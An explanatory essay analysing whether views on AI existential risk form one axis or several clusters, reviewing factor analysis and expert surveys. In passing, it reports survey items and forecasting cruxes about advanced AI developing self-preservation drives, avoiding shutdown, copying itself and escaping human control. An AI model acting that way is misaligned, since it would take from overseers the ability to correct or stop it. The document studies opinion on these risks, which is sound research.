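When *c* is 0.6, a person's total score summarizes all four answers well, and it makes sense to speak of one axis. When *c* is 0, capability and control are two separate, equally important dimensions.

Even if all four questions were unrelated, each factor would explain 25% of the variance, so a factor that explains half is weaker support for an axis than it sounds. The correlations are a better guide to how well one belief predicts another. Squaring the correlation between two answers gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. When *c* is 0.2, people's AGI timelines account for only 4% of the variation in how hard they think alignment is, compared with 36% when *c* is 0.6.

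The second factor separates people like Ana, who worries more about control, from people like Ben, who worries more about capability. Ana and Ben could have the same total score but opposite scores on the second factor.

Strictly speaking, this calculation is a principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper first removes the part of each answer that is unrelated to the others, which changes the percentages here but not the basic pattern. The correlations are invented, and real surveys could produce any of the three cases.

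### Axis or clusters

An axis describes how answers to different questions go together, whereas a cluster is a group of people who give similar answers. People could be spread evenly along a single axis from calm to worried, or they could form two clusters at its ends. They could also form several clusters in a plane, with views on capability along one dimension and views on control along the other, so that no single line passes near all of them.

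Two clumps can look like an axis even if there is no constraint within either of them. Imagine two camps of equal size, and suppose that the four answers are completely unrelated among the members of each camp. If the camps' averages on every question are 2*d* apart, measured in standard deviations within a camp, the correlation between any two questions in the whole population is

*d*² / (1 + *d*²)

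When the camps' averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, *d*² is 1.5 and every correlation is 0.6. The first factor then explains 70% of the variance, the same share as for a genuine axis. Knowing someone's camp would help us predict their answers. But once we knew it, learning that they expected AGI unusually soon would not help us predict their view of alignment any better.

Aldrich and colleagues recommend analysing each party separately to avoid this mistake. When they did this for the US Senate, they found much weaker evidence for a small number of dimensions. A comparable test for views on AI doom would measure correlations within groups such as safety researchers, as well as across all respondents.

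Clusters can also hide constraint when they link the same opinions in opposite ways. Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg used a 2004 election survey to group Americans by how their opinions fitted together. In one group, according to *Finding patterns of meaning* (2024), people who supported progressive economic policies tended to oppose liberal positions on moral issues. If two opinions have a correlation of 0.6 in half the population and −0.6 in the other half, the overall correlation can be zero even though one opinion helps predict the other within each half. This could happen with AI if some people think that more capable systems are harder to control, while others think they are easier to control because they understand instructions better.

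### A factor or an index

We can find a single factor without knowing whether it causes people's answers. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives the example of *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests. Most psychologists treat *g* as a "reflective" variable, meaning a real attribute, such as general mental ability, that causes people's scores. The alternative is to treat it as a "formative" variable, which results from the scores, as a pupil's average mark results from their marks in each subject.

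A person's p(doom) might reflect a general attitude, such as distrust of technology, that also influences their views on timelines and alignment. Or they might calculate it from separate estimates, as Carlsmith did with his six stages, in which case it is an index.

An index can combine beliefs that are unrelated to each other. If we add up four unrelated answers with equal variances, the total has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them because each is part of the total. Pessimism about alignment is likewise an ingredient of p(doom), so a survey could find that the two correlate even if beliefs about AI form no axis. Better evidence would be that the ingredients of p(doom) correlate with each other, or that p(doom) predicts opinions that play no part in calculating it, such as concern about misinformation.

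Changing someone's mind is another way to distinguish a factor from an index. If p(doom) is an index, convincing a person that alignment is difficult should raise it without affecting when they expect AGI. If it instead reflects a factor, a general attitude that influences all their answers, then changing that attitude should also change when they expect AGI.

Converse also used "constraint" in a second, dynamic sense, in which changing one belief leads a person to change others. Coppock and Green (2022) found no such effect in a sample of political elites, even though elites' opinions correlate. One of their experiments suggests that people may be more likely to scold elites for holding inconsistent positions, which could explain the correlation. Prominent doomers and accelerationists may face similar pressure, which could make their opinions correlate even if none depends on another.

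### Correlation without a single cause

Psychologists had already argued about what correlations can show. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that any two columns in a table of correlations among test scores were roughly proportional, as they would be if one general ability contributed to every test. He took this as evidence that such an ability exists.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced the same pattern with dice. The score on each of ten imaginary tests was the total of a certain set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. Tests correlated when they shared dice. For example, one test had 20 dice and another had 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or about 0.24.

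Thomson and his students threw 145 dice 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys. The results passed Spearman's test for a general factor, although Thomson had deliberately left one out. He calculated that he would need more than a thousand subjects to begin to distinguish his table of correlations from one with a general factor.

The four questions about AI could work the same way. Suppose that people's answers depend on four unrelated considerations, each of which affects three of the questions equally. How fiercely companies compete, for instance, might affect timelines, alignment and governance but not takeoff. Each answer depends on three considerations and shares two of them with any other answer, so the correlation between any two answers is 2/3. The first factor explains 75% of the variance, even more than in the 0.6 example, although no consideration affects all four answers.

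Thomson argued that this arrangement of the dice, and many others, would count as proof of a general factor under Spearman's test. He said he had not shown general ability to be a fiction, and he conceded that he had not arranged the dice at random.

Thomson later replaced the dice with many small "bonds" in the mind, any of which might contribute to any test. Tredoux (2025) argues in *A gaggle of g's* that a bond able to help with every test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson had assumed the general ability he was trying to do without. This is a good objection to the later theory but not to the dice experiment, because no die in that experiment affected more than half of the tests.

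The idea of overlapping causes is also plausible in itself. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* argues that it is hard to dismiss because it seems impossible to design a test that measures only one thing. Questions about AI have the same problem. When people estimate how hard alignment will be, their answers partly reflect how powerful they expect the systems to be.

An axis that comes from overlapping considerations can predict the answers to these questions as well as one with a single cause. Strong correlations alone would therefore not show that doomers are simply pessimists or that sceptics simply trust technology. However, an axis that comes from overlapping considerations may fail to predict answers to a new question that involves none of them.

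## Evidence on whether beliefs about AI risk move together

Few studies have asked the same people enough questions about AI to show whether their answers correlate. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspected that they do, for the bad reason that people may decide how frightening AI is and then answer every question to match.

### Heninger's suspicion

Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, got the idea from a 2019 survey of climate experts. Experts who expected severe damage from climate change, and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it, were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) than their less pessimistic colleagues. Heninger thought this was backwards, because people who expect current efforts to fail should be keener to explore alternatives. He guessed that each expert had a "general factor of doom", a feeling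 about how bad the problem was, which shaped their answers about damage, mitigation and geoengineering.

A less troubling explanation is that an expert who sees the climate as fragile and poorly understood could consistently expect severe damage from warming and also fear the side effects of cooling. To distinguish the two explanations, Heninger proposed asking about things with no obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. A general feeling of doom could make even those answers correlate.

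He then listed nine questions about AI. Two were about capability: when someone will develop AGI, and how abrupt the takeoff will be. Five were about alignment: whether slightly wrong values would be nearly as good as the right ones, how hard it is to teach an AI values, how hard it is to build one that accepts correction, whether small failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment. The other two were how hard it would be to design good rules for AI research and how hard it would be to enforce them.

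Even if each of the nine questions had only one pessimistic and one optimistic answer, there would be 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations. Heninger suggested picking one at random and trying to write a plausible future around it. If many combinations are plausible, it would be surprising if most people held one of the few in which nearly all the answers are pessimistic or nearly all are optimistic.

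He accepted that some pairs of answers ought to correlate, but people disagree about which. For example, many would expect early AGI to go with a fast takeoff, but Christiano expects it to go with a gradual one, because useful AI systems would then appear earlier and speed up the research that follows.

Heninger wrote that he had no good evidence for his suspicion, only a "vague impression". He looked at three pairs of answers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers in each pair did not seem to correlate. For example, he compared the chance that humans lose control of human-level AI and go extinct with the chance that such AI arrives within ten years. He couldn't tell whether the researchers had several detailed models of the future or "don't even have a simple model". He also thought the survey was probably the wrong test, because his suspicion was about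 AI safety researchers.

Noise might also have hidden a correlation. If half the variation in the answers to each of two questions is random, a true correlation of 0.6 shows up as only 0.3, which is easy to miss on a graph. Estimates of AI risk are sensitive enough to wording to make this plausible.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

The closest thing to the survey Heninger wanted came three years later, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field invited 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

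Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He based the statements on the most common objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers.

| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
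| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
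| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The figures in the safety researchers' column probably come from just seven people, because all nine means are multiples of one-seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example, and 4.71 is 33/7). Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten of the 111 people.

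Field found that beliefs about AI risk tended to cluster into two views. In the "AI as a controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. How serious people thought the risk was also correlated strongly with how soon they wanted AGI built.

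These links may be fairly weak. Field's diagram of the two views includes any correlation of at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. He chose the diagram's five statements because they had the strongest correlations, so the diagram can't show how far the pattern extends. His appendix plots the correlations for two of the nine statements, on AGI being too far away and on AI welfare, and refers readers to an online repository for the rest.

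Differences between professions could account for part of the pattern. Safety researchers rated the claim that the risks are overstated about 1.8 points lower than other people did, and the claim that we can always turn AIs off about 1.6 points lower. If they were about 8% of the sample, these gaps would produce a correlation of roughly 0.14 between the two answers, even if the answers were unrelated within each profession. That is more than half the correlation required for a link to appear in the diagram.

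Field calls the two sets "worldviews", but he grouped statements rather than respondents, so his results don't show how many people hold all the beliefs in either set or whether the experts form two camps.

### Two views or two ends

Field's two views are opposite ends of one axis if people who accept one reliably reject the other, and separate dimensions if many people agree with parts of both.

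Some of his results fit a single axis. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. The two views also partly contradict each other, since an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself might resist being turned off.

However, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Because those shares add up to 120%, at least about 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a risk can be smaller than the most extreme warnings suggest and still deserve attention. But a good number of respondents were then on both sides of what is supposed to be a single divide.

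The wording may also have made one axis look like two. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. All the tool and agent statements are assertions, so this habit would strengthen the positive correlations within each set and weaken the negative ones between them. Reversing half the statements would reduce the problem.

The statements outside the diagram give less support to a general axis. Views on AI welfare had little correlation with the rest, although safety researchers were a point more sympathetic than academics or industry staff. Few people in any profession thought safety work a waste of time, and industry staff rejected this most firmly. The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated highly with other beliefs, but it combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, so it is a poor measure of when people expect AGI. At most, Field's survey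 supports an axis of opinion about whether people can control AI, and it gives little reason to think that this axis also covers how quickly AI will improve.

### Familiarity with safety research

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some technical terms. A third had either never heard of the alignment problem or only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Only 2% were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method, but just over 40% were as unfamiliar with each of two more advanced machine learning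 terms.

People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

The correlations are fairly weak, so they are limited evidence that unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas makes people sceptical of the risks. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. The influence could also run the other way, because people who see AI as a tool have little reason to read about instrumental convergence. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms, so a sceptic could just as easily attribute their worry to ignorance of engineering.

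Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did not find the same pattern when they surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event. At the event, Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, their estimates had no significant correlation with how much they had already heard about the subject. Afterwards, those who had heard more gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25), because newcomers had raised theirs the most.

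The audience was already unusually worried, with a median estimate of around 50%, and correlations are harder to detect when opinions fall in a narrow range. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people who know more about AI safety are always more worried.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people with very different estimates of AI risk spend eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the results. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant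 spent 31.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

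An existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than many definitions of doom because it excludes cases where AI systems take permanent control without causing either outcome.

The groups hardly converged, although each could summarize the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, only partly because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

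Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates, and focused on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That figure is an average over both possible answers, and one of them could have a larger effect. Still, answering these questions by 2030 would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

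The two groups agreed on some questions about AI, whereas they would have disagreed on all of them if p(doom) marked a position on a very general axis. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at most intellectual work this century. They disagreed about how long AI would take to become far more capable than people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

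The concerned group was more worried on all four of these points, but this is weaker evidence for an axis than it seems, because the institute chose participants for their extreme estimates. If p(doom) is the product of the probabilities of several steps, a person can reach 25% only by giving every step at least 25%. People with a high p(doom) must therefore be fairly pessimistic about each step, even if beliefs about the steps are unrelated in the wider population. A sceptic can reach 0.1% by doubting a single step and accepting the others, so sceptics can disagree more with each other about the steps.

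The results for the next thousand years are further evidence against a very general axis. That question also covered more outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being, and the groups' medians were only ten percentage points apart. Many of the sceptics also thought their own estimates for 2100 were worryingly high.

### A larger panel of experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger survey that the institute has since run, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Experts disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter thought drugs discovered with AI would bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. Across the questions that let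 experts express uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

Profession explained very little of this disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists two groups at a time, and only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. However, they did not treat safety researchers as a separate group, and safety researchers' views differed from those of other respondents in Field's survey.

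Neither result shows whether there is an axis, because both treat each question separately. Experts would disagree just as much on each question whether the same people always gave the fastest forecasts or different people did each time. Since the same panel answers every month, the institute could test for an axis by correlating individuals' answers about timelines, control and catastrophe.

Group averages from 2026 suggest that people who expect AGI sooner are not always more pessimistic about it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Yet more superforecasters (70%) than experts (58%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public expected slower progress than either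 group on a test of AI's ability to complete long software tasks, but only 42% expected a positive effect.

Averages can hide the opposite pattern among individuals. Within each group, the people who expect AGI soonest could still be the most worried.

### Why answers might correlate

The correlations in these studies have at least four possible explanations, and several could be true at once.

Some answers correlate because one is a reason for another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The report defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress increases the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

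Suppose all experts considered only slow and rapid progress, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. An expert who gave rapid progress a probability of *q* would then put the overall risk at 2% + 8% × *q*, which is 2.8% when *q* is 10% and 9.2% when *q* is 90%. The experts' opinions about progress and risk would correlate perfectly, though none of them would have the bias that Heninger suspected.

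But the highest of these estimates would be only about three times the lowest, while the final medians in the 2023 collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined catastrophe differently, but disagreement about the pace of progress doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. An axis made entirely of logical links would also add little to what we could learn by asking about each step separately.

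The axis would be much more informative if each person's beliefs about AI risk came from a single idea of what AI is. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a tool, or as an agent, can use that idea to answer questions about off switches, self-preservation and takeovers. Their position on the axis would then help predict their answers to questions they haven't been asked.

This explanation has the best support, at least among people who have thought about AI risk for some time. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group tended to start from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting. The groups' models therefore differed in what counts as good evidence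 as well as in what AI is like.

*Why They Disagree* reaches a similar conclusion from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. More generally, the guests disagreed about existential risk mainly because their beliefs about causes and their forecasts differed. However, language models extracted these arguments, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

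Heninger attributes this pattern to mood. The explanation resembles the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression of a person affects how people judge everything else about them. If mood drives people's answers, their p(doom) may predict many of their other opinions very well, but it is evidence about their temperament rather than about AI. Nine gloomy answers from one person would then be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

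There is little direct evidence for this. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration expected very powerful AI and gave a 30% chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, so they were not optimistic about everything. Field also randomly assigned his respondents one of four articles to read before they rated the statements again. One was a vivid account of near-term superintelligence by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions changed little whichever article people read. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per article, and a short reading may not alter anyone's mood. It would be better to check, as Heninger suggests, whether people who are gloomy about AI are also gloomy about unrelated subjects.

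Social sorting could produce the same correlations if people adopt the opinions of those around them or seek out those who already agree. Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence of such influence. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The researchers think this is most likely because people would take it as a sign of important new evidence if trusted peers changed their minds, though wanting to fit in could have the same effect.

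People may also misjudge what their peers believe. AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly thought their colleagues did. If they had simply copied what they took to be the majority view, they would have expected AGI sooner. Their mistake suggests that a community's opinions can seem more uniform than they are, even to its members.

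If an axis came from social sorting, it would predict people's answers only while the same groups stayed together, and it might fail if a new issue divided them. People at the same point on the axis would also not have reached their views independently, so a hundred similar estimates from one community might provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

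## How positions cluster when more than one question is asked

A single question about doom can only rank people along one axis. Several researchers and commentators have compared views on AI by asking more questions, or by sorting what well-known people say in public, and their groupings range from three camps to five worldviews. Few of these groupings look like a line with doomers at one end and accelerationists at the other.

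### Hope and fear on separate scales

On a single left-right axis, hope and fear about AI are opposites. The survey in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) can test this. In March and April 2022, Bao surveyed 2,352 scientists at US institutions who had published AI-related research. They rated the likelihood of five benefits and five risks of AI from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The benefits included better health and a stronger economy, and the risks included greater inequality and lost jobs but not extinction.

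The scientists' ratings of AI's benefits were almost unrelated to their ratings of its risks, each accounting for less than 1% of the variation in the other. If hope and fear were opposites, the scientists who rated the benefits highest would have rated the risks lowest.

Bao divided the scientists into groups by latent class analysis, and in 2025 published a second grouping, with Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, by latent profile analysis. Latent profile analysis assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with its own average answers, and looks for the groups that make the actual answers most probable. Latent class analysis does the same with answers sorted into categories. The 2025 figures below come from a summary by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

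| Group | Benefits | Risks | Latent classes, 2022 | Latent profiles, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent | high | high | 41% | 40.9% |
| Positive | high | low | 23% | 20.6% |
| Negative | low | high | 21% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguous | medium | medium | 9% | 28.8% |
| Indifferent | low | low | 6% | 0.2% |

In both analyses, about 41% of the scientists thought large benefits and serious harms were both likely. On a line from fear to hope, they would fall in the middle, next to people who expect little of either.

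The sizes of some other groups depended heavily on the method. The negative group had about 460 members in the first analysis and about 220 in the second. A likely reason is that the first analysis reduced the seven-point scale to three categories, so "likely" and "certain" counted as the same answer. It also left out about 150 people, mostly because their work had little to do with AI, but that cannot explain why it found more negative scientists.

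Bao also dropped two of the ten effects from the 2022 grouping, less biased decisions and a change in "what it means to be human", because answers about them were related to both the benefits and the risks. Dropping them was a reasonable way to get two clean scales, but it made hope and fear look more separate than they were in the full set of answers.

A correlation near zero can also hide two opposite tendencies. People who expect AI to become very powerful may rate all its effects as more likely, good and bad alike, whereas people who like AI may rate the good effects as more likely and the bad ones as less likely. Suppose a scientist's rating of the benefits is *p* + *v* and their rating of the risks is *p* − *v*, where *p* is how powerful they expect AI to be and *v* is how much they like it. If *p* and *v* are unrelated, the covariance between the two ratings is

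var(*p*) − var(*v*)

This is zero when people differ as much about AI's power as about its value. The ambivalent and indifferent groups would then be at opposite ends of one dimension, expected power, and the positive and negative groups at opposite ends of the other, value. The ten questions did not measure expected power directly, so this is only a possible reading.

The survey is also limited because only 8% of the scientists Bao contacted took part, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT. The general public may divide differently from scientists. *Whose AI?* (2022) grouped 2,700 American adults by their answers to the same questions and found no group that expected high benefits and low risks.

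### Camps and doctrines

The blog post *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a self-described "very oversimplified" personal overview, divides experts into "doomers", "worriers" and "dismissers". The camps overlap a good deal on p(doom), although their names suggest three separate ranges. Doomers often give more than 95%, while worriers give anything from less than 0.1% to more than 90%. Some worriers want to push ahead with AGI research because they think alignment work needs more advanced systems to study, while others consider this reckless.

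Dismissers think existential risk from AI should play no part in policy. The post gives five possible reasons:

- Dangerous AI is very far away.
- AI will improve gradually enough for society to adapt.
- Alignment will be easy.
- The proposed remedies are worse than the problem.
- It would not be so bad if AI replaced humanity.

Someone who gives either of the last two reasons could have a high p(doom), so policy and values partly define the camp, much as they define the accelerationists in AFP's guide.

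The members of a camp don't necessarily share a theory either. According to the post, doomers usually believe that intelligence has a "secret sauce", which an AI either has or lacks. They expect that an AI that acquired it would soon far outstrip people, and that alignment methods developed on earlier systems would stop working. The post names Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, as prominent doomers. But a commenter objected that Leahy is worried because he thinks there is *no* secret sauce left to discover, so developers need only more data and computing power to reach AGI. According to another comment, some people find the secret sauce reassuring, because they expect an AI that had it to be moral as well as intelligent.

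Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sorted predictions instead of people. From experts' public statements, they identified three "doctrines":

- **Dominance:** whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and be able to overpower every rival.
- **Extinction:** humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and will probably die out or lose power permanently.
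- **Replacement:** AI will take over much of the work people do, but countries and economies will continue in recognisable form.

Two questions are enough to produce these doctrines: whether AI will become overwhelmingly powerful and, if it does, whether its makers will be able to control it. The second question matters much less if the answer to the first is no, which leaves three positions. Either AI will not become overwhelmingly powerful, or it will and its makers will be able to control it, or it will and they won't.

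P(doom) distinguishes the extinction doctrine from the dominance and replacement doctrines, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other, even though they have very different consequences for policy. As Amadori and colleagues point out, a country whose leaders believe in dominance might go to extremes to stop a rival from developing advanced AI, while leaders who believe in replacement would find this unnecessary and provocative.

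Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts fit more than one of the three doctrines. Amodei, whom AFP counts as a doomer, appears under all three. They cite him on the need for democracies to stay ahead in AI, list his p(doom) under extinction, and treat his essay on AI's benefits as an example of replacement.

In 2025 a participant in a fellowship on AI and human reasoning made a larger map, from posts on X. He started with about 50 hand-picked accounts and used data on who followed whom to find other influential ones, leaving out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. A language model summarised up to 1,000 recent posts from each of about 740 accounts, and he then used AI to group the summaries into five worldviews:

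| Worldview | Main belief |
| --- | --- |
| Pragmatic safety establishment | AGI is coming soon, and good institutions and technical safeguards can make it safe |
| High p(doom) | Superintelligence will kill everyone by default, so governments should halt its development |
| Frontier capability maximisers | More computing power and data will produce AGI, and responsible developers should get there first |
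| Open-source democratisers | Open models are safer than leaving AI in the hands of a few companies |
| Paradigm sceptics | Current methods will not lead to AGI, and the harms AI already does deserve more attention |

Only one of the five groups is named after p(doom). The open-source group disagrees with the others mainly about who should control AI, and someone could agree with it whether they put the probability of doom at 1% or 20%.

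These worldviews are weaker evidence than groups based on people's own answers. A language model summarising someone's opinions may turn scattered remarks into a consistent philosophy, which would make the groups look more distinct than they are. People also post about what they want to argue for, so the groups may reflect the causes they support more than the probabilities they assign.

### Two kinds of near-zero estimate

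A person can put the probability of doom near zero because they think AI will stay weak, or because they expect superintelligence to be benign. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, so either belief can lead to the same low estimate.

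This gives four "survival stories". AI may never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Or it may become extremely powerful but do no such harm, either because its goals don't lead it to (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the four chances of failure multiplied together, as with Carlsmith's stages.

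Someone can therefore have a very low p(doom) because they trust a single protection. The figures below are invented. Carol expects a technical plateau, while Dev expects superintelligence but is confident it will be aligned.

| | Carol | Dev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau fails | 1% | 100% |
| Cultural plateau fails | 50% | 100% |
| Alignment fails | 50% | 1% |
| Oversight fails | 50% | 10% |
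| P(doom) | 0.125% | 0.1% |
| P(doom) once extremely powerful AI exists | 25% | 0.1% |

Carol and Dev would both appear at the bottom of a p(doom) scale. But Dev expects AI to transform science and the economy, while Carol may think investors are wasting their money. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, neither plateau has happened, so Carol's estimate of doom rises 200-fold to 25%, and Dev's stays the same.

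They would also want different things from governments. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that people who expect a technical plateau need to do very little, whereas those relying on alignment should try to create conditions in which AI systems are content to coexist with people. Those relying on oversight need monitoring and accident prevention, and those counting on a cultural plateau should use AI accidents to win support for a ban.

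It can be hard to tell what a person's estimate rests on. Herrington lists LeCun's estimate of the chance of extinction as below 0.01%. *Three camps* places him among people who think alignment will be easy, but Amadori and colleagues cite him as someone who expects slow progress because he thinks current methods will not produce AGI. These beliefs are compatible, but his p(doom) does not show how much he relies on each, and therefore how worried he should be if progress speeds up.

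Rob Bensinger's "AI Views Snapshots" (2023) can separate the two kinds of estimate. Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, invited people to give probabilities for a dozen statements and mark which other answers they thought a reasonable, informed person could give. Several statements concern "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. One is that AIs will be *able* to disempower humanity within ten years of STEM+ AI's arrival, and another is that they *will* do so. Dev could give a high probability to the first statement and a very low one to the second.

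One reader who filled in a snapshot put the chance that AIs would disempower humanity below 1%, mainly because he thought alignment was very easy. He was much less sure that AIs would be unable to do it, and leaned towards the lower part of a 1–50% range.

The snapshots don't sort people into groups, which preserves these differences but makes it harder to summarise many people's views. Even answers to their detailed questions can be misread. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, gave a 99% chance that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but only a 1% chance that it would exist by 2100. Tang explained these seemingly contradictory answers by saying that human scientists would improve so much between those dates that AI would no longer be better than them.

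### Pessimists who do not expect extinction

Not every pessimist about AI is a doomer. Doom or Bloom's *How will AI change our future?*, an interactive chart from 2026, shows public figures on a scale from "Doom" to "Bloom" and lets visitors map their own worldview. Another label, "Civilizational change", appears to mark a second axis for how much AI will alter society.

The site seems to list its figures in order from Doom to Bloom. Yudkowsky is first and Soares is second. Ed Zitron, a writer who argues that the AI industry is a financial bubble, is fourth, just ahead of Hinton. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, researchers known for criticising the harms of existing AI and the hype about future systems, come before Bengio. LeCun is near the Bloom end.

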